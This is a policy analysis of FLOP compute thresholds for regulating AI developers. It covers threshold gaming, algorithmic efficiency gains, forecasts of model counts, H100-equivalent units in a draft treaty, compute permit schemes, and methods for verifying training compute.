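A developer can honestly stay under a threshold by training less. Heim and Koessler count this in favor of thresholds, because using less compute produces a weaker and therefore less risky model. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, cutting a run to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP raises the error by 2.9% if the planned run was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and by 27% if it was 5 × 10^25. Few developers would accept the larger increase to avoid paperwork, but the smaller one is barely above what they can reliably measure. Models are therefore likely to cluster just under each threshold, as happened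 with chips designed for China.

Developers can also move models between categories. Hooker points out that under the revoked US executive order, a developer could have avoided the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences just under half of its training data. Meta's Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, could work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.

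FLOP thresholds lack one protection that futures markets have. When an index is wrong, someone loses money and has a reason to investigate, but nobody is paid less when a developer undercounts its training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters for undeclared training runs.

### From operations to danger

The case for thresholds links compute to a model's error, error to capability, and capability to risk. None of these links is exact, and the inaccuracies compound. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. A futures contract with such a weak correlation to a firm's costs would be a poor hedge.

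Hooker, then head of the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer, concludes that thresholds as written are likely to fail. Lawmakers never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Larger models tend to write more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but this is already true far below either threshold. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. And two models trained with the same compute pose different risks if only one had safety training.

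Small models have also overtaken large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker notes that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Llama 3 8B is 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute, because it trained on far more text. Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Gupta and colleagues, and the simple formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. That gap is still large, and it shows that the same FLOP count indicates a different level of capability from one year to the next.

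Gupta and colleagues argue that data matters as much as size. In their example, UniLSeg scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images with 170 million parameters, while the general model PaliGemma scored 73.4 with 3 billion. This is weak evidence against the EU threshold, because that threshold covers only general-purpose models. It is better evidence that some dangerous tools will be small and specialized, so a threshold for general-purpose models will miss them. Gupta and colleagues also report that image classification models became more accurate within a year while using 42% fewer operations. Those appear to be the operations for processing one image, not for training, so the example is little evidence about training compute.

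Among models of similar age, compute and ability are still linked. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, and in tests on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish 10^24 FLOP from 10^26, but not 10^25 from 2 × 10^25. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that scores vary substantially at similar compute, largely because developers do different things after pre-training. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, yet Transformer reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

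Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute a crude proxy but, unlike Hooker, conclude that it should be used only as a first filter before testing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

A crude filter can be worth having if it is easy to apply and misses few dangerous models. A FLOP threshold saves work by reducing the number of models to examine. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as were above 10^25. A harmless model above the threshold leads to some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model below it gets no special attention, so the case for the filter depends on how many dangerous models fall below it.

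### The same ability for less compute

That number should grow as developers learn to train better models with fewer operations. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The last column shows how soon an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need only 10^24.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), as Epoch AI converts it | 2.2 times | 2.9 years |
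| Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3 to 4 times | 1.7 to 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, best guess | 10 times | 1 year |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| The same MIRI analysis, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, looked at the model that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. Its analysis therefore measures how quickly developers behind the frontier can catch up.

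Epoch AI estimates with 80% confidence that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance by between 2 and 50 times a year, and it found published estimates from 1.1 to 300. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless fit to its data would show an improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, a year.

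Some of the measured progress may not help small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a modern transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less to match one trained with 3 × 10^16. If better designs help most at large scale, part of the apparent drop in training compute comes from the growth of training runs, and developers with little compute benefit less. That would favor thresholds. However, the experiments were below 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the trend to 10^23.

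As the compute needed for a given ability falls, whether a threshold should fall or rise depends on its purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if developers can build catastrophically dangerous models with less compute, regulators must lower the threshold, until at some point a single consumer GPU might be enough and the approach would stop working. But the AI Act defines the class its threshold identifies by comparison with the most advanced models, which use more compute every year, so that threshold would have to rise. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was right for both purposes at the start. After two years at Epoch AI's rates, no single number could suit both, because the threshold would need to be 10^23 FLOP to track a fixed ability and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to track the frontier.

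Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than a particular level of ability, which gets harder to follow as methods improve. Regulators would then examine an ability when it first appears but might lose sight of it as it spreads. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that, since January, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months. Regulators who learned of a dangerous ability from a frontier model would have about four months before anyone could download a similar model.

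### Distillation, practice and longer answers

Distillation can shorten the delay. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance on language tests with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a model distilled from one trained with 10^26 FLOP would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU and California thresholds. But DistilBERT is a small, early model, and distillation has saved much less compute elsewhere.

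Reinforcement learning also weakens compute as a proxy for capability. The scaling laws that justify thresholds describe pre-training, and Erben and colleagues report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and long reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. The EU counts reinforcement learning compute, which keeps the total complete, but nobody has shown that an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds as much capability as one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate the trend.

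FLOP thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer (inference), although it can make up for missing training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests this has limits, since a GPT-4-level model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute. But the paper also shows a case in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Adding inference to the total would make a model's status depend on who was using it and how. The paper suggests that a rule might cover systems above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and also some above a lower threshold, which could apply to models built to reason at length.

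*Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari's September 2026 study, keeps thresholds as a first screen and looks for controls that work while a model is in use. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting that use, and finds that companies already sell or run the underlying technology for 15 of them. One author assigned the ratings, and a second person who checked seven agreed exactly on five. The controls hold up only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has only modest skills. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model.

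Inference is also harder to monitor than training. A cloud company can easily identify a customer who rents thousands of chips for two months of training, but inference comes as huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, and checking them means looking at what people ask. Regulators who tried to limit inference by cluster size would also face the same problem as traders, because memory often limits inference more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

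### How many models are above the lines

Developers disclose too little for an exact count of the models currently above 10^26 FLOP. On Epoch AI's list of 33 models, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that level, and Epoch AI calls the Opus 4 estimate speculative.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals. They assumed that compute for AI work would grow about fourfold a year, that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and that developers would divide it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. If these assumptions are right, each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

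| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI itself forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The two forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Neither is a forecast of how many models the EU will regulate, since some models are never offered there and some successors count as the same model as their predecessors.

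If the forecasts are right, the EU threshold already covers several times the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would come closer to that number. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they recommend raising the threshold to that level and reviewing it regularly. Kumar and Manning also tested an automatic threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. If the largest took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This approach would consistently cover 14 to 16 new models a year.

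Hooker proposes a similar moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released that year. A developer could not know its percentile until the year was over, which is too late to secure a training run. Kumar and Manning's version avoids this problem if the regulator announces the threshold for three months at a time. But the regulator would need a reliable figure for the largest model, and that model's developer may want to keep the figure secret.

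### Choosing models by other measures

A FLOP count can be corrected for better training methods, but the result is too uncertain for a legal test. Researchers call the corrected figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base date. If a model is trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP a year after that date, Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain puts its effective compute at 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's 80% range puts it anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 10^26.

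Capability tests come much closer than FLOP counts to measuring danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and limits on release. Tests could also define which systems count as frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, however much compute it took.

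Such tests come too late to protect a training run against theft. Heim and Koessler add that a developer could adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much, whereas cutting compute makes the model weaker. Tests also go out of date and cost money, so it helps to know which models to test first.

Spending tests apply to companies, so they avoid deciding which operations belong to which model. A company's bill covers its teacher models, failed experiments and reinforcement learning together, along with any small models it builds. But the bill also includes the cost of serving customers, so a company that only runs other people's models might qualify. Dollar thresholds go out of date too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate about 90 times higher.

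*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers thresholds based on the developer generally undesirable. California's law still includes a revenue test, but revenue is no better a guide to danger than spending is.

Hooker would replace compute as the sole measure with a risk index that combines several measures. An index that averages its parts has the same flaw as weighted scores for chips, in which plenty of memory makes up for slow arithmetic. If a regulator scores compute, number of users and skill at biology from 0 to 1 and averages them, a small, little-used model with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.4, while a model that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.5. The regulator would look first at the second model, although the first is much better at biology.

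Separate tests avoid this, but the result depends on whether a law requires all of them or any one. California's fullest duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so they miss a well-funded laboratory with no product. A rule that applied when a model met either a compute or a capability threshold would cover that laboratory, and also a distilled model once someone had tested it. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used. Few small developers would volunteer for testing, so a regulator would need its own staff to examine models that a compute threshold had not flagged.

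## Could one unit serve both markets and regulators, and who would maintain it?

The $100 million cost test in California's vetoed SB 1047 needed a market price for compute, and the indexes behind the proposed futures contracts could supply one.

### The price of 10^26 operations

To turn operations into dollars, a regulator has to choose a chip, a precision, a utilization rate and a rental price. For H100s at 16 bits:

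cost = operations ÷ (989 trillion FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × utilization) × price per GPU-hour

At 30% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 94 million GPU-hours, or about 128,000 of CME Group's proposed contracts, and cost $220 million at $2.35 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October, $2.74 from an index of rentals from specialist companies and $3.53 as the median advertised rate across 36 listings. The table shows the cost of 10^26 operations in millions of dollars.

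| Utilization | $1.80 an hour | $2.35 an hour | $2.74 an hour | $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 253 | 330 | 385 | 496 |
| 30% | 169 | 220 | 257 | 330 |
| 50% | 101 | 132 | 154 | 198 |
| 60% | 84 | 110 | 128 | 165 |

The highest figure is almost six times the lowest for the same number of operations. Even with an accurate price index, the regulator could not determine the cost if it still had to guess utilization.

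At $2.74 an hour, 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at any utilization below 77%, so SB 1047's cost test would hardly matter today. It could have mattered a year ago, when the cost at 50% utilization was about $95 million, just under the limit, based on the one-year H100 rate of October 2025, but $157 million or more based on SemiAnalysis's composite index.

The cost also depends on the chip. The same operations take about 41 million hours on B200s at 30% utilization, which would cost $151 million at SemiAnalysis's April price of $3.68 an hour. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an "implied" B200 price of $9.52 in late November, which would bring the cost to $392 million. A law would have to name the index, the chip and the length of rental, and provide a substitute in case the publisher discontinued the index.

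An index with legal force would also give developers a reason to influence it. With the index at $1.64, a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations at 50% utilization would cost $101 million. If the index fell by three cents on the day training began, the cost would drop below $100 million and the law would not cover the model. As with futures, basing the cost on a longer average of the index would make such a drop much harder to arrange.

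Developers could use the same index to hedge, but a new market might not have enough sellers. A company that spread 94 million GPU-hours over three months would need about 43,000 CME contracts for each month to hedge that use.

### Limits written in H100-equivalents

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty drafted at MIRI, uses the H100 as a legal unit. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on AI that could far surpass humans.

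The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Separate machines count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast enough connections or work together on one job.

The draft would also ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

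Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly so that the hardware limit would support the training limits. At 8 bits and 50% utilization, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP each second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, since the researchers expect inspectors to struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

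A limit on speed alone would let through chips with slow arithmetic and plenty of memory, so the draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB per cluster, the total for 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeds either limit is covered.

| Chip | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 17 | 10 |
| B200 | 8 | 7 |
| MI300X | 13 | 7 |
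| H20 | 107 | 14 |

Two separate limits avoid the flaw in weighted scores and suit a regulator, who only needs to know whether a cluster is covered. But a buyer deciding how many H20s to accept in place of an H100 would get two different answers from the same table.

Small rounding differences in the definition still matter. Under US export rules, the H100 has a TPP of 15,832, slightly above the draft treaty's figure. Sixteen H100s would therefore total 253,312, just over the draft's limit of 253,184, unless the treaty specified how to round.

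The draft treaty also treats precision differently from the EU guidelines. It counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation presumably counts as two. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits would then count as 1.2 × 10^24 and be illegal under the treaty, though the EU guidelines would count it as 6 × 10^23.

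### Tradable permits

A permit system would combine trading and regulation, because a government would issue the unit and companies would buy and sell it. Since all permits would be interchangeable by law, traders would not have to agree on what different chips are worth, but the government would have to decide how many permits each chip or job needs.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for inference, modeled on the trading of pollution allowances. They leave training out because they think a cap on it would damage research. Each large company would get free allowances every year and could sell or save any it did not use:

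allowance = FLOP the company uses × benchmark energy per FLOP × adjustment factor

The adjustment factor could favor companies that run on clean power. Bornstein and Bedi express the benchmark in watts per FLOP, which mixes a rate (power) with a total (operations), but the scheme works with energy per FLOP instead.

Suppose two companies each use 10^26 FLOP a year, the benchmark is one trillionth of a joule per FLOP, and the adjustment factor is 1. Each gets 27.8 million kWh. A company whose chips use 20% less energy than the benchmark needs only 22.2 million kWh and can sell the rest, while one whose chips use 25% more needs 34.7 million kWh and must buy the difference.

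The scheme rewards efficient chips more than efficient models. A company whose model needs twice as many operations for the same answer would receive twice the allowance. Total allowances would also grow with the companies' use of compute, so the cap would not be a firm limit.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under their system, but the proof assumes that allowances have a fixed positive price. In their model, a company weighs the error of its AI against its costs and chooses

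FLOP used = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Here k sets how quickly more compute reduces error, a is the cost of an operation, and b is the price of an allowance for one operation. If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, compute use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The formula does not include the number of allowances, but in a real market, if the government issued too many, b would fall towards zero and most of the reduction would disappear.

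They also rate the H100 at 133.8 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, less than a seventh of the figure in the treaty draft. Nvidia publishes both numbers, the lower for the chip's general-purpose circuits and the higher for its matrix-multiplication circuits, which do most AI work. A government that issued permits in FLOP and estimated use from GPU-hours would have to specify which rating applied.

The other proposal is "Plan A", a scenario in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries in the scenario limit the growth of computing and robot production to fourfold a year and let companies trade permits. In the scenario's 2032, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and a robot permit costs around $200,000.

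According to the review, the robot caps would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. China would oppose a per-person limit because that would shrink its lead in robots, and the United States would oppose caps based on the number each country already had. Both countries would also argue over what counts as a robot.

The conversion rate for compute could change how chips are designed. If Plan A counted only peak speed, an H20 would need 0.15 of a permit, although it can generate an answer for a single user faster than an H100. Chip makers would then design chips with little arithmetic speed and a lot of memory bandwidth, as Nvidia did for China. Counting memory size, as the treaty draft does, would raise the H20's requirement to 1.2 permits.

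Permits would also create wealth for whoever received them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey ways to share the gains from AI, including state-issued compute and robot permits. They expect compute and robots to become the main bottleneck on growth once AI can do all essential work, and to account for a rising share of income. But they think giving everyone a stake in capital, or an income funded by taxes on it, is more likely to reduce inequality permanently than permits are.

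### Who keeps the definition up to date

Anyone who maintains a unit of compute has to revise it as chips and training methods change. Possible maintainers differ in how fast they can act and what they want from the unit.

| Maintainer | Example | How the definition changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange or index publisher | Corn grades allowed in Chicago futures | The exchange amends its rulebook, usually for later contracts | It earns money from trading and can drop a product |
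| Government agency | TPP in US export rules | The agency issues a new rule | The definition can shift with foreign policy |
| Legislature | California's 10^26 threshold | Lawmakers pass an amendment | Slow |
| Standards body | China's national standard for measuring compute | Experts agree on a new edition | Slow, and often voluntary |
| Treaty organization | Scher and colleagues' proposal | Technical staff propose changes, which member governments can veto | One government can block a change |

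Scher and colleagues propose a technical body whose head could change a FLOP threshold or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the governing council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

Exchanges already amend contracts quickly, but they care about what attracts traders. If H100 rentals became rare, CME could drop the H100 contract, as it dropped eight electricity futures in 2023, and a law that depended on the index could lose the price it relied on. A legislature would keep the definition in force but might leave it unchanged for years after it became outdated. An agency can be slow too. For example, the European Commission has yet to use its power to amend the EU threshold.

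Standards bodies could write rules for both markets and regulators, but they would need information that developers keep secret. Erben and colleagues call for standard methods of measuring training compute and include sample guidance, but they had to base much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees. Among the makers of reasoning models they mention, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods and how it divided its compute. They say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

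A European standard for general-purpose models would be the obvious place for a common counting rule, but the Commission has not yet requested such a standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites seven principles of compute accounting that Casper and colleagues proposed to make totals harder to manipulate. They accept that technical ambiguities leave loopholes.

The work could be divided as it is in the grain trade, where the US Department of Agriculture defines No. 2 corn and the Chicago exchange sets the premium or discount for other grades. For compute, a public body could test each chip and publish its speed at every precision, its memory and its power use. Exchanges could cite those figures in their contracts, and regulators could use them to check reported FLOP. Exchanges and regulators would then share measurements without having to agree on one conversion rate between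 chips.

### Who checks the figures

Inspectors can weigh corn, but nobody can tell from a finished model how many operations its training took. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips. The table lists the main methods for checking compute.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, on-site inspection, and software that recognizes training jobs when the operator cooperates |
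| Needs engineering work | Identity checks on cloud customers, a registry of chips, and software that locates chips by signal delay |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

Billing records cannot give an exact FLOP total, because the provider does not know the precision or utilization, but they can show that a developer stayed below a threshold. At 8 bits and full speed, an H100 needs about 1.4 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, so a developer that used fewer H100-hours at 8 bits or more must be below it. For 10^26 FLOP, the figure is 14 million hours. Regulators could clear most small developers this way and ask for more detail only from those that used more hours.

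An index publisher and a regulator could use the same records. Both need the chip and the hours, while the publisher also needs the price and the regulator the customer. But providers might be less willing to share data with an index if a regulator could use it against their customers.

One cloud provider's records can miss a training run that a developer splits among several providers. Researchers have calculated that a developer could divide the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM into 58 jobs of 10^22. Unless the providers compared records, each would see only a small part of the run. Cloud records also miss companies that own their chips, including several of the largest developers. Inspectors would have to visit those companies' data centers or estimate their activity from electricity use, which alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such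 as weather simulation.

Software can identify training jobs from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

A counter on the chip would measure operations directly. The H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and operators can access them through the chip's built-in software. The study cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get enough of them into use. It predicts that chip manufacturing will become less concentrated between about 2032 and 2036, which would weaken governments' leverage to require such counters. If work began now, secure counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.
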